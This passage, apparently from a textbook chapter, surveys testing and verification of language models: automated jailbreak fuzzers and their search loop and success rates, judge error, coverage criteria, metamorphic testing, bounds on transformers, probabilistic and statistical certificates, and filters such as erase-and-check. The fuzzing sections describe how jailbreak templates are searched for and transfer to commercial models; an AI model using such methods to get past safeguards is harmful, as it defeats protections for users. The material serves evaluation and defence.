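A fuzzer can brighten a pixel by 0.01, but the smallest change it can make to a text is a whole character, and even that can change a model's answer. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, describe a classifier that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Changing "How" to "Htow" doesn't affect its answer, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reverses it. To keep the correct answer unchanged, Ren and colleagues rule out swapping words and allow only synonyms, changes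 of tense and repetition.

Text also has no useful box of nearby inputs. Every token has a number in the model's vocabulary, but neighbouring numbers belong to unrelated words. The model converts each token into a list of values called an embedding, but most points in a box around an embedding correspond to no real text, as with the boxes in safeNLP.

A language model usually draws each token at random from the probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can cause a violation on one run and not on the next. If a prompt causes a violation 10% of the time, the chance of seeing none in five runs is $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$, and a tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Always taking the most probable token makes the test repeatable, but users may not run the model that way.

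Finally, "this answer helps with a crime" can't be written as an inequality between output values, so a person, a classifier or another language model has to judge the answer.

ACT's batch fuzzer doesn't yet work on transformers. Zhang and Sui write that it would need token embeddings as inputs, attention masks, and a measure of coverage for attention heads or hidden states. An attention mask sets which tokens each token may use. Prompts in a batch differ in length, so the shorter ones are padded, and the mask makes the model ignore the padding. Attention heads pass information between tokens, and hidden states are the values passed from one layer to the next.

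### The loop of a prompt fuzzer

Most prompt fuzzers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Such a prompt has two parts: the forbidden request and a template, the text around it. The fuzzer keeps the request fixed and varies the template:

1. Choose a template from the pool, which starts with templates written by people.
2. Have another language model rephrase, shorten or expand it.
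3. Insert the request and send the prompt to the model under test.
4. Have the judge read the answer.
5. Keep the new template if the judge reports a violation.

*GPTFUZZER* (2023), an early tool of this kind, compares several ways of choosing the next template. One treats the choice as a bandit problem, in which the fuzzer must balance templates that have often worked against those it has hardly tried. The usual rule for this resembles the formula ABONN uses to choose between cases. Another method, tree search, also records which template came from which, so the fuzzer can follow a promising line of descendants without abandoning the others.

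Tree search did best in these tests, with the bandit rule second. The full tool's best template worked for 60% of requests, and its best five together worked for 87%. When the fuzzer took the templates in turn, the figures were 29% and 59%.

Later tools change individual parts of the loop. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026) mutates the chat template, which is the fixed markup that separates the developer's instructions from the user's message. It also learns a lightweight rule-based judge.

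A harder problem is that a well-defended model refuses almost everything, so almost every template gets the same score and the fuzzer can't tell which failures came close. Xu, Roslan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronFuzz*, replace this feedback with a continuous signal computed from the model's activations. They compared their tool with LLM-Fuzzer, which relies on judged answers, using 100 harmful questions and five open models:

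| Model | Solved by unmutated templates | Solved by LLM-Fuzzer | Answers LLM-Fuzzer needed per success | Solved by NeuronFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 18% | 93% | 180 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 97% | 215 | 100% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 36% | 100% | 184 | 100% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4% | 49% | 244 | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0% | 48% | 304 | 96% |

A question counts as "solved" if the tool found at least one template that worked for it. NeuronFuzz generated only one answer per success, to confirm the result. Its advantage is largest on the two models that refuse most often, where success feedback should be least informative. However, the tools also mutate templates differently, so the table does not isolate the effect of the feedback.

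NeuronFuzz needs access to the model's weights, but the templates it finds can also work on other models. Xu and colleagues optimised templates on two open models and tested them on six commercial models without further search. The best template worked for 44% of requests on average, from 17% on Grok-4.5 to 85% on Gemini-2.5-Pro. Keeping the weights secret is therefore only a partial defence against this kind of search.

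### When the judge is wrong

Suppose a fuzzer makes 1,000 attempts and 1% of them cause a real violation. The judge recognises 90% of real violations (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers. It then flags 9 of the 10 violations and about 49 of the 990 harmless answers, so only 9 of about 58 flags are real. In general, if $p$ is the share of attempts that cause violations, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is

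$$\frac{p s}{p s + (1-p) f}.$$

If the same judge scored a model that fails on 40% of attempts, 360 of its 390 flags (92%) would be real failures. A judge can therefore be reliable when tested on a weak model but produce mostly false flags on a strong one.

The judge's errors also distort the success rate. In the first example the judge reports a rate $r$ of 5.85%, almost six times the true rate. A tester who knows $s$ and $f$ can correct it:

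$$p = \frac{r - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.0585 - 0.05}{0.9 - 0.05} = 0.01.$$

But the correction is delicate when violations are rare. If the tester believed that $f$ was 4.5%, the estimate would be 1.6%.

Real judges can be much worse than this one. *JailMeter* (2026) compares eight judging methods on one set of answers. One, a fine-tuned classifier, had an accuracy of 80.3%, a sensitivity of 84.9% and a precision of 53.5%, so just over half of its flags were correct. These figures imply that about 22% of the answers were real violations and that the false-alarm rate was about 21%. If only 1% of answers were real violations, about 4% of this judge's flags would be correct. StrongREJECT, a judge with a more detailed scoring scheme, instead missed most violations, recognising only 25.7% of them.

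A fuzzer compounds the judge's errors because it keeps every template that the judge flags and mutates it again. Over time, its pool can fill with templates whose answers the judge misclassifies. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports that published success rates can depend more on the judge than on the attack. It proposes a judge that replaces one open-ended decision with several simpler tasks and is designed to avoid false alarms, even if it misses some violations. The paper acknowledges that an attack could still be adapted to exploit this judge.

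Xu and colleagues used two judge models and had people decide whenever the two disagreed. If both judges had the error rates of the first example and made their mistakes independently, they would agree on about 8 real violations and 2 or 3 false ones. People would have to read about 96 disputed answers and would find nearly 2 more violations. About 80% of the final list would be real violations, compared with 15% for one judge. The true gain is probably smaller, because two models are likely to misjudge some of the same answers.

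### Coverage inside a language model

A transformer consists of a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. If $h_i$ holds the values that enter block $i$, then

$$h'_i = h_i + \mathrm{Attn}(h_i), \qquad h_{i+1} = h'_i + \mathrm{MLP}(h'_i).$$

To measure coverage, a tester has to choose a layer and a token. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, got the clearest results from attention layers at the last token of the prompt, which can draw on all the tokens before it. Measuring further into the answer made different kinds of prompts harder to tell apart. The researchers ruled out criteria that need each neuron's range on the training data, because storing the internal values for just 8,000 prompts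 took 5.2 terabytes.

Adding 500 jailbreak prompts to 1,500 ordinary prompts raised neuron coverage in the attention layers by 15.2% on average over four models. Adding 500 undisguised harmful requests instead raised it by 6.2%, and adding 500 paraphrases of the ordinary prompts raised it by 3.2%. In the MLP layers, the jailbreak prompts raised coverage by only 3.0%.

The largest increase in coverage in the attention layers, 24%, was on Pythia-12B, a model without safety training, so coverage may respond to the odd wording of jailbreak prompts rather than to their harmfulness. Zhou and colleagues also trained a detector on the number of active neurons in each block. It was 93.6% accurate on average, but it wrongly flagged 5% to 18% of a new collection of harmless questions, depending on the model.

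Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, ran a more demanding test. They started with harmful prompts and added either harmless instructions or successful jailbreaks. A useful safety criterion should reward only the jailbreaks. The average of five neuron-level criteria did the reverse:

| Prompts added | Neuron-level criteria | Concept-based criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions, first collection | +21.6% | +0.8% |
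| Successful jailbreaks, first collection | +9.6% | +7.7% |
| Harmless instructions, second collection | +43.3% | +2.7% |
| Successful jailbreaks, second collection | +12.9% | +17.9% |

Plain neuron coverage hardly moved in either case, because it was already close to 100%.

The concept-based criteria are Wei and colleagues' own. They run 100 harmful prompts through the model and extract the 64 directions $v_j$ along which the hidden states vary most. For a new prompt $x$ with hidden state $h(x)$, the strength of concept $j$ is

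$$f_j(x) = v_j \cdot (h(x) - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average over the 100 prompts. The simplest criterion is the share of concepts for which at least one test prompt exceeds a threshold. These criteria ignore most harmless text, but they barely distinguish jailbreaks from ordinary harmful prompts on the first collection, where adding more of the latter raised them by 5.8%. They also depend on the 100 prompts. When test prompts came from other categories of harm, the criteria for combinations of concepts fell by 34%, so a tester can't rely on them to reveal a kind of harm that nobody thought to include.

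Coverage is better at measuring variety than at detecting errors. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with test sets made by slightly altering a small sample of them. Coverage ranked the sets correctly by diversity in 26 of 33 combinations of model and criterion. The researchers also compared the effect of adding inputs that fooled the model with that of adding equally noisy inputs that did not, and the difference in coverage averaged only about 0.3 percentage points.

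Two experiments tested whether coverage improves the search. Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 altered texts with each of several strategies. The classifiers mislabeled 15.9% of the texts made by random mutation, 16.0% of those guided by neuron coverage, and 20.5% of those guided by three criteria together. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. The third is a real improvement, but coverage may not be the cause. The guided versions could mutate a text again after it had added coverage, whereas the random version apparently mutated only the original texts. Repeated changes take a text further from its original, which by itself makes errors more likely. Ren and colleagues also give no running time for random mutation, so readers cannot compare what the strategies achieve in equal time.

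Zhou and colleagues ran a small trial on Llama-2-7B-Chat. In each of five rounds, GPT-4 rewrote the current jailbreak prompts, and the fuzzer kept either the versions that added the most coverage or, for comparison, random ones. By the fifth round, there were 32 successful prompts with coverage-based selection and 12 with random selection. The result supports coverage guidance, but the trial began with only five prompts.

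Neither experiment compares coverage with success feedback, which a prompt fuzzer would otherwise use. NeuronFuzz beat a fuzzer with success feedback, but its signal measures progress towards a violation and doesn't reward novelty. The results so far therefore favour using signals from inside the model, but they don't show that rewarding new behaviour is the best way to use them.

### Testing for false and inconsistent answers

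Metamorphic testing works on text as well as on images, and it doesn't need a judge of harm or a list of correct answers. The simplest relation is that a paraphrase should get the same answer. Other relations specify how the answers should differ. For example, a database query for customers in France should return a subset of the customers in Europe.

*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) presents a tool with 36 such relations. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes the main experiment, which ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2. On average 18% of the tests failed, and for some relations up to 80% did. Some of these failures are false alarms, because a paraphrase can change the meaning slightly. A failure also doesn't identify a line of code to correct. A developer can refine the prompt or filter the output, but the cause may lie in the model's weights.

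Random output adds another source of false alarms. If a model gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, two runs on the same question disagree with probability $2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 9.5\%$. A tester should measure this rate first and count only disagreement above it as sensitivity to wording.

Paraphrase tests miss errors that a model makes consistently, such as always naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) calls these errors consistent hallucinations and describes tools that use outside knowledge to catch them. Drowzee takes facts from sources such as Wikipedia and derives new ones by logical rules. For example, a rule can combine "the Louvre is in Paris" and "Paris is in France" to derive that the Louvre is in France, which gives the tester a question with a known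 answer. MetaRAG checks variants of an answer against documents the system has retrieved.

Differential testing, which DeepXplore used on images, can catch the Sydney error if a second model answers correctly. But correct text answers can differ in wording, so the tester again needs a judge to decide whether two answers agree.

### Fuzzers, gradient search and human red teams

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before others do. Xu and colleagues compared NeuronFuzz with four automated methods on the same 100 questions. The ranges cover the five models:

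| Method | Questions solved | Answers per success | Seconds per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based prompt search (GCG) | 0–97% | 1 | 587–634 |
| Genetic search (AutoDAN) | 19–94% | 15–54 | 470–725 |
| An attacking language model (PAIR) | 37–100% | 16–22 | 43–59 |
| Fuzzing with success feedback (LLM-Fuzzer) | 48–100% | 180–304 | 98–134 |
| Fuzzing with an internal signal (NeuronFuzz) | 76–100% | 1 | 51–73 |

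GCG generates few answers but does a lot of computation between them, and it solved none of the questions on GPT-OSS-20B. PAIR is the fastest on some models and, unlike GCG and NeuronFuzz, needs only the model's answers. However, the times cover only the questions that a method solved, which favors methods that solve only the easy ones. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR took 45 seconds per success and solved 43% of the questions, while NeuronFuzz took 73 seconds and solved 96%. NeuronFuzz also needs about 18 minutes of preparation per model, or 11 seconds per question when spread over 100 questions.

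The number of solved questions is a poor measure of how varied the findings are. When Xu and colleagues looked for templates that each work for many requests, five templates covered at least 90% of the requests on four of the five models. A hundred successes may therefore come from a handful of weaknesses. A developer who wants to repair the model first needs to group these successes by weakness, just as a tester needs to know how many properties ACT's thousands of violations refute.

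Using a variety of attack methods matters because a defence may stop one method's prompts and miss another's. GCG tends to produce strings that no person would write, and a filter for improbable text catches many of them. When Zhou and colleagues tried such a filter on Llama-2-7B-Chat, it caught 81.5% of the GCG prompts but only 9.4% of the jailbreaks from a large collection built with readable templates. A developer who tested the filter only with GCG would have greatly overestimated its effectiveness.

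Human testers are slow and need expertise, which limits how many prompts they can try. Xu and colleagues did not compare their fuzzer with a human team, so we don't know how much effort a team would need per finding. But the fuzzer started from 64 templates in a public collection, and people settled the cases on which the judges disagreed. The fuzzers described here send one prompt and read one answer, whereas a person can hold a conversation over several turns and notice a kind of harm that nobody had described to the judge.

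## Proving properties of language models

A prompt fuzzer can find a harmful answer, but it can't show that none exists. A proof would need bounds on everything the model can compute, and these are much harder to get for a transformer than for a ReLU network.

### Why attention is hard to bound

An attention layer turns each token's embedding into three lists of numbers: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares token $i$'s query with every token's key, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

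$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j.$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query, and softmax is the function that produces the attention weights. Every multiplication in a feed-forward network involves a fixed weight, but in attention the query and the key both depend on the input, so the verifier has to multiply two uncertain numbers. It has to do this again when the attention weights multiply the values.

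Suppose $x$ and $y$ both lie in [−1, 1]. Their product also lies in [−1, 1], and interval arithmetic finds exactly this range. But if $y = x$, the product is $x^2$, which lies in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic still gives [−1, 1], because it allows impossible combinations such as $x = 1$ and $y = -1$. It similarly allows impossible combinations of query and key when a token attends to itself, because both come from the same embedding.

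Linear bounds keep track of such connections, but the surface $xy$ is shaped like a saddle, and no single plane fits closely under all of it. Two planes that lie below it are

$$xy \ge -x - y - 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad xy \ge x + y - 1.$$

They follow from $(x+1)(y+1) \ge 0$ and $(1-x)(1-y) \ge 0$. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verifier for transformers, which always uses the plane on the left. If $y = x$, this plane is $-2x - 1$, which can be as low as −3, so the bound is worse than the interval's. The other plane can also reach −3, but the average of the two is −1 everywhere.

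Newer verifiers therefore adjust the mixture. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, write the higher of two planes $L_1$ and $L_2$ as $L_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(L_2 - L_1)$. The ReLU's lower line has an adjustable slope $\alpha$, which the verifier can improve by gradient steps as in α-CROWN. For $y = x$, the lower bound is

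$$-2x - 1 + 4\alpha x \;\ge\; -1 - |4\alpha - 2|,$$

which is −3 at $\alpha = 0$ and −1 at $\alpha = 0.5$. No mixture reaches the true minimum of 0. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, show that every mixture has the same average distance from $xy$. Average tightness therefore can't guide the choice, and the verifier has to tune each mixture to the property it is trying to prove.

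Softmax adds another difficulty because each weight depends on every score. With two tokens whose scores lie in [−1, 1], each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If both tokens have value 1, the output is 1 because the weights sum to 1. Bounding each weight separately ignores that constraint and gives an output range of 0.24 to 1.76.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) computes exact bounds on attention's softmax-weighted average when each score has its own interval and the values are fixed. To find the lowest possible output, the method sorts the tokens by value, gives the $m$ lowest-valued tokens their highest scores and the rest their lowest scores, and tries every $m$ from 0 to the number of tokens. With values 0, 1 and 3 and scores in [−1, 1], the four candidates are 1.33, 0.43, 0.66 and 1.33, so the minimum is 0.43. For 512 tokens, the method checks 513 candidates instead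 of all $2^{512}$ combinations of highest and lowest scores.

On a small network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, this raised the share of correctly classified images proved robust at a radius of 0.03 from 20.3% to 77.8%. In a synthetic test, however, the share of properties proved fell from 18% with four tokens to zero with 32. Looser bounds explain only part of that fall, as the average distance between the proved bound and the best attack grew from 0.46 to 0.53. The longer inputs were also closer to real violations, because the margin left by the best attack shrank from about 0.25 to 0.07.

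Errors also build up with depth. Changing one word affects only that word's embedding at first, but the first attention layer spreads the uncertainty to every position, and each later layer multiplies quantities that are already uncertain.

Text generation makes verification harder because each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next. If the bounds don't determine which of two tokens the model would produce, the verifier has to continue with both. If this happens at every step, there are about a billion possible texts after 30 tokens. Enclosing both tokens' embeddings in one box avoids the branching, but the box also contains all the points between them that don't correspond to any token.

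### From three layers to TinyBERT

Shi and colleagues tested classifiers that label film or restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The networks had up to three layers, with roughly half a million weights in each. For every word in ten reviews, they computed how far its embedding could move, in straight-line distance, with a proof that the label stays the same. They also replaced the word with every other word in the vocabulary to find the nearest one that changes the label. The averages were:

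| Reviews and layers | Proved radius, intervals | Proved radius, linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp, 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST (films), 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST (films), 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST (films), 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

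The distance to a harmful replacement hardly changes as a network gets deeper, but the proved radius falls steeply. With intervals, the radius shrinks by a factor of at least 300 with each added layer. Shi and colleagues left out BERT, a widely used pretrained text model, because they thought it too hard to bound tightly. They also removed part of the usual normalisation step from their own networks to tighten the bounds.

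*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) presents DeepT, a verifier that uses zonotopes with special rules for softmax and for products of two uncertain values. Bonaert and colleagues report average radii 28 times larger than those of the best earlier method. Huang and colleagues instead describe DeepT as faster than Shi's approach but no more precise. Both descriptions could be right, because they may refer to different versions of Shi's approach, one fast and the other slower and purely backward.

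Later work has improved individual steps. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) improved the softmax bounds and tested them on a film-review transformer. Huang and colleagues' adjustable mixtures modestly raised the average proved radius on three-layer Yelp networks, from 0.130 to 0.142, but one query can take 100 seconds instead of 21.

Adjustable mixtures help more in deeper networks. Liu and colleagues' verifier proved radii up to 3.6 times larger than Shi's on six-layer networks with roughly nine million weights, excluding word embeddings. On TinyBERT, a compact version of BERT with four layers and about 14.5 million parameters, the radii were up to 2.7 times larger. These are among the largest text models with proved radii, but a language model with 70 billion parameters has almost 5,000 times as many parameters as TinyBERT. The proofs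 also cover changes to only one word, and the networks only choose between two labels.

Most language models are decoder-only transformers, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) presents ARC-Tran, a method for training such networks to be robust to many kinds of input edits and certifying that they are. The method applies to the architecture most language models use, but it doesn't address the size of current models.

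### The embedding gap

Even a proof for a large radius around a word's embedding may cover few real sentences. If no other word's embedding lies within 0.072 of the original word's, a proof at that radius covers only the original sentence, because none of the infinitely many other points in the region corresponds to a word.

A radius large enough to include synonyms can also include words with opposite meanings. Training tends to place words with similar uses near each other, so "bad" can be closer to "good" than a synonym is. Suppose "good" lies at (0, 0), "great" at (0.5, 0) and "bad" at (0, 0.4). Any circle centered on "good" that includes "great" also includes "bad". A correct review classifier would have to change its answer inside that circle, so it would violate the property.

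A tester can avoid this by enclosing only the intended replacements. In the example, a narrow box around "good" and "great" leaves out "bad". DeepT certified classifiers against attacks that can replace every word in a long sentence with any of its synonyms. If each of 20 words has four options, there are about a trillion possible sentences, so bounding them all at once takes far less computation than checking each one. But a list of synonyms for each position doesn't cover paraphrases that change the order or number of words.

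The safeNLP benchmark uses one embedding for each whole sentence, so its boxes can include paraphrases of different lengths. A separate language model computes the embedding, a long list of numbers that a further step reduces to 30. A classifier with about 4,000 parameters then decides, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine.

Proofs for this benchmark cover only the small classifier. They don't show that the language model places every paraphrase inside the box, or that every point in the box has the same meaning. Marco Casadio and colleagues, who developed the approach behind the benchmark, call this mismatch the embedding gap. It can be large even if the box's limits on each input separately include most paraphrases. If a new paraphrase has a 95% chance of falling within the limits on each of 30 independent inputs, its chance of lying inside the whole box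 is $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%. A tester should therefore report the share of unseen paraphrases that fall inside the box alongside the proofs.

### Bounding the probability of a bad answer

Researchers have proposed weaker guarantees for full-size models. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to the verifiers in earlier sections. It fixes the prompt and bounds the probability that the answer passes a check, which can be any deterministic test of the text, such as a search for leaked addresses.

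BEAVER runs the model to get exact next-token probabilities instead of approximating the network, and keeps a tree of possible answers. At each step it takes the most probable unresolved text from the tree. If the text is a complete answer, BEAVER applies the check. Otherwise it runs the model once more and adds every possible next token to the tree.

Suppose a model starts its answer with "No" 70% of the time and "Sure" 30% of the time. After "No", it stops in 90% of cases, so the complete answer "No", which passes the check, has a 63% probability. After "Sure", it gives a leaked address and stops in 80% of cases, so this failing answer has a 24% probability. The remaining 13% is unresolved. The probability of passing therefore lies between 63%, if every unresolved answer fails, and 76%, if they all pass. Bounds computed this way are sound however early the search stops.

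Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts per task. They called a prompt risky if the model has more than a 10% chance of failing the check on it, and safe otherwise. Some prompts remained undecided:

| Model | Toxic text: risky / safe / undecided | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
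| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

On toxic text, BEAVER found 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a baseline that samples answers and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones it has seen. That baseline is unusually strict because its results also have to be certain. Ordinary statistics would do much better than this baseline. If 12 of 20 sampled answers are toxic, for example, a model with a true rate of 10% or less had a chance below one in ten million of producing that many. Sampling 20 answers of 32 tokens takes 640 runs of the model, about as many as BEAVER needed for most models on this task.

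A prompt that counts as "safe" here may still produce a violation one time in ten. To establish a rate below one in a million, BEAVER would have to resolve almost the whole distribution.

Long answers make that impossible. If every token has a probability of 0.9, even the most likely continuation has a probability below 0.1% after 66 tokens, and about $10^{-23}$ after 500. In these two tasks, BEAVER stopped exploring texts once their probability fell below 0.1%. The experiments therefore cut answers off after 32 tokens, or 16 in a test for leaked email addresses, and treated the text up to that point as complete. A model could pass just because its answers start with a harmless introduction.

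BEAVER can also test whether a model's written reasoning predicts its answer. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled reasoning from two models and kept the samples in which the draft code was secure. In 22% of these samples for one model and 49% for the other, the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of being insecure, a risk that someone reading only the reasoning would have missed.

### Certificates over many prompts

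A guarantee about one prompt doesn't cover other wordings. Statistical certification instead samples prompts at random from a defined distribution and bounds the failure rate over the whole distribution. LLMCert-B, a framework by Isha Chaudhary and colleagues, applies this method to bias. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) generalises it with a programming language for describing such distributions.

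For example, to test conversations with several turns, the tester draws a graph in which each node is a harmful question and lines connect questions with related meanings. A random path through the graph is one conversation, and the tester checks whether it contains a harmful answer from the model. If seven of 100 conversations contain one, the standard Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.9% to 13.9% for the true rate. When there are no failures, the one-sided version of the method gives the rule of three.

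Statistical certification needs no access to the weights and works for models of any size. Chaudhary and colleagues found that Qwen-VL, a model that reads images, gave safe driving advice at most 10% of the time in scenes with right turns in the rain. They argue that statistical certificates are the strongest guarantee possible for deployed language models. BEAVER is a partial exception because its result for each prompt is certain. Chaudhary and colleagues also combine the two methods.

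In such a combination, the certified chance that Qwen3-4B would reveal private email addresses was at least 24%. Wadhwa and colleagues used their own prompts and found that at least 42% of them were risky for each of their five models, including Qwen3-4B. The figures measure different things over different prompts, so neither is the model's overall leak rate. Like the rule of three, a certificate doesn't cover an attacker who searches for the worst prompt.

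The judge's verdicts on the answers can be wrong too. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) extends statistical certificates to imperfect judges, using a set of human-labelled answers to better justify the correction for a judge's error rates. However, any bias in those labels carries over into the certificate, and the paper warns against relying on such certificates alone when the stakes are high.

### Filters with guarantees

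Researchers can also prove properties of a filter around the model. Erase-and-check, which Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, protects against an attacker who appends a string to a harmful request. It removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit, and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If the filter flags any version, the system refuses the prompt.

If the attacker added at most 20 tokens, one of the 21 versions is the original request, so the system is guaranteed to refuse if the filter flags that request on its own. This guarantee doesn't cover requests that the attacker has reworded or that the filter already misses. Checking 21 versions also causes more false alarms. With a filter that wrongly flags 1% of texts, the system could refuse up to 19% of harmless prompts if the filter's mistakes on the 21 versions were independent.

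A filter on the output can give a guarantee that holds for every prompt. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) describes one for chatbots that should stay on a single subject. A general model $L$ proposes an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. A second model $G$, trained only on text about the permitted subject, computes how likely $y$ is without seeing the prompt, so an attacker can't influence it. The system accepts an answer of $N$ tokens only if

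$$\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le k,$$

and otherwise tries again, up to $T$ times. An accepted answer has $L(y \mid x) \le e^{kN} G(y)$, so the probability that the whole system produces $y$ is at most $T e^{kN} G(y)$ for any prompt.

Suppose $G$ gives each token of a 50-token bomb recipe a probability of one in 10,000 on average, so that $G(y) = 10^{-200}$. If $e^k = 100$ and $T = 1$, the bound is $10^{-100}$. This bound applies only to one exact text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{235}$ texts of that length, so the bounds for all the harmful ones could add up to more than 1. The filter also does not prevent bad advice on the permitted subject.

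### Proofs about circuits

Researchers can also try to prove that an explanation of how a model works is correct, rather than bounding the model's outputs. In interpretability research, a circuit is a small part of a network that is thought to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by running it on some examples, with the rest of the network fixed at constant values, and comparing its output with the full network's.

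Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, check a circuit over a whole input region instead of on examples. They join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that feeds both the same input. They then use α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen amount. In their experiments on image networks, tiny changes to the input broke circuits that had passed tests on sampled inputs.

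They also define what it means for a circuit to be as small as possible. Removing components one at a time isn't enough to check this. For example, if a circuit combines $x_2$ and two copies of $x_1$ by exclusive-or, the two copies cancel and the result is $x_2$. Removing only one copy changes the result, but removing both does not.

The method only works on networks small enough for the verifier to handle, and joining two networks makes the problem larger. Hadad and colleagues did not apply it to language models. A proof for a language model would show that an explanation of its behaviour is accurate within a region. That would help in judging interpretability research, but it wouldn't establish that the behaviour is acceptable.

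### Can proof make AI safe?

In May 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a far more ambitious use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their proposal combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, with a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which anyone can check, that the system meets the specification within the world model. The proof may instead show only that harm is sufficiently unlikely.

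A language model could write a small controller or a plan together with a proof, and a simple checker could reject anything without a valid proof. Nobody would then have to trust the language model or prove bounds on it, however large and opaque it is. The difficulty of bounding attention is therefore a weak objection to the proposal, although it rules out the most direct approach, which is to prove bounds on the transformer itself.

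Specifying what to prove is a more serious problem. Engineers can define a minimum distance between two aircraft, but nobody has a mathematical definition of harmful advice or, as Albarghouthi says, of correct translation. BEAVER relies on substitutes such as a list of email addresses, a set of code patterns and a toxicity classifier. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that ordinary benchmarks depend on the same checks. That is a fair defence of BEAVER, but these checks leave gaps that are unacceptable in a proof that needs to cover everything an AI system might do.

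In his August 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson focused on the world model. He argued that a proof applies to a mathematical description, and that nobody can describe the physical world accurately enough for strong guarantees against the most important threats. For example, proving that a DNA synthesis machine can never make anything harmful would require predicting what any sequence does in a human body, and getting better at finding proofs wouldn't provide the biological knowledge needed to do that.

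Supporters accept that a guarantee is only as reliable as its world model. One response is to have the model allow several outcomes wherever the science is uncertain. This is another form of over-approximation and has the same drawback, since a model that allows too many outcomes can't support a useful proof. Another response is to watch for events that the model didn't allow and switch to a simpler system when one occurs.

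In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues consider many theories of the world, each with a probability based on the evidence, instead of trusting a single world model. Their method rejects an action if a sufficiently plausible theory predicts too much harm. The guarantee assumes that the correct theory is among those considered, and it still requires a definition of harm.

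The supporters have the better case for narrow systems whose surroundings engineers can already model, such as a controller with five inputs, while the critics have the better case for a general-purpose assistant, because the effects of its answers depend on what people do with them. Between these cases, engineers can sometimes replace a specification that is impossible to prove with a weaker one. Nobody can prove that a DNA synthesis machine will never make anything harmful, but engineers could prove that its software rejects every sequence on a fixed list of known pathogens. That proof would be useful, although it wouldn't stop someone from ordering a new pathogen that isn't on the list.
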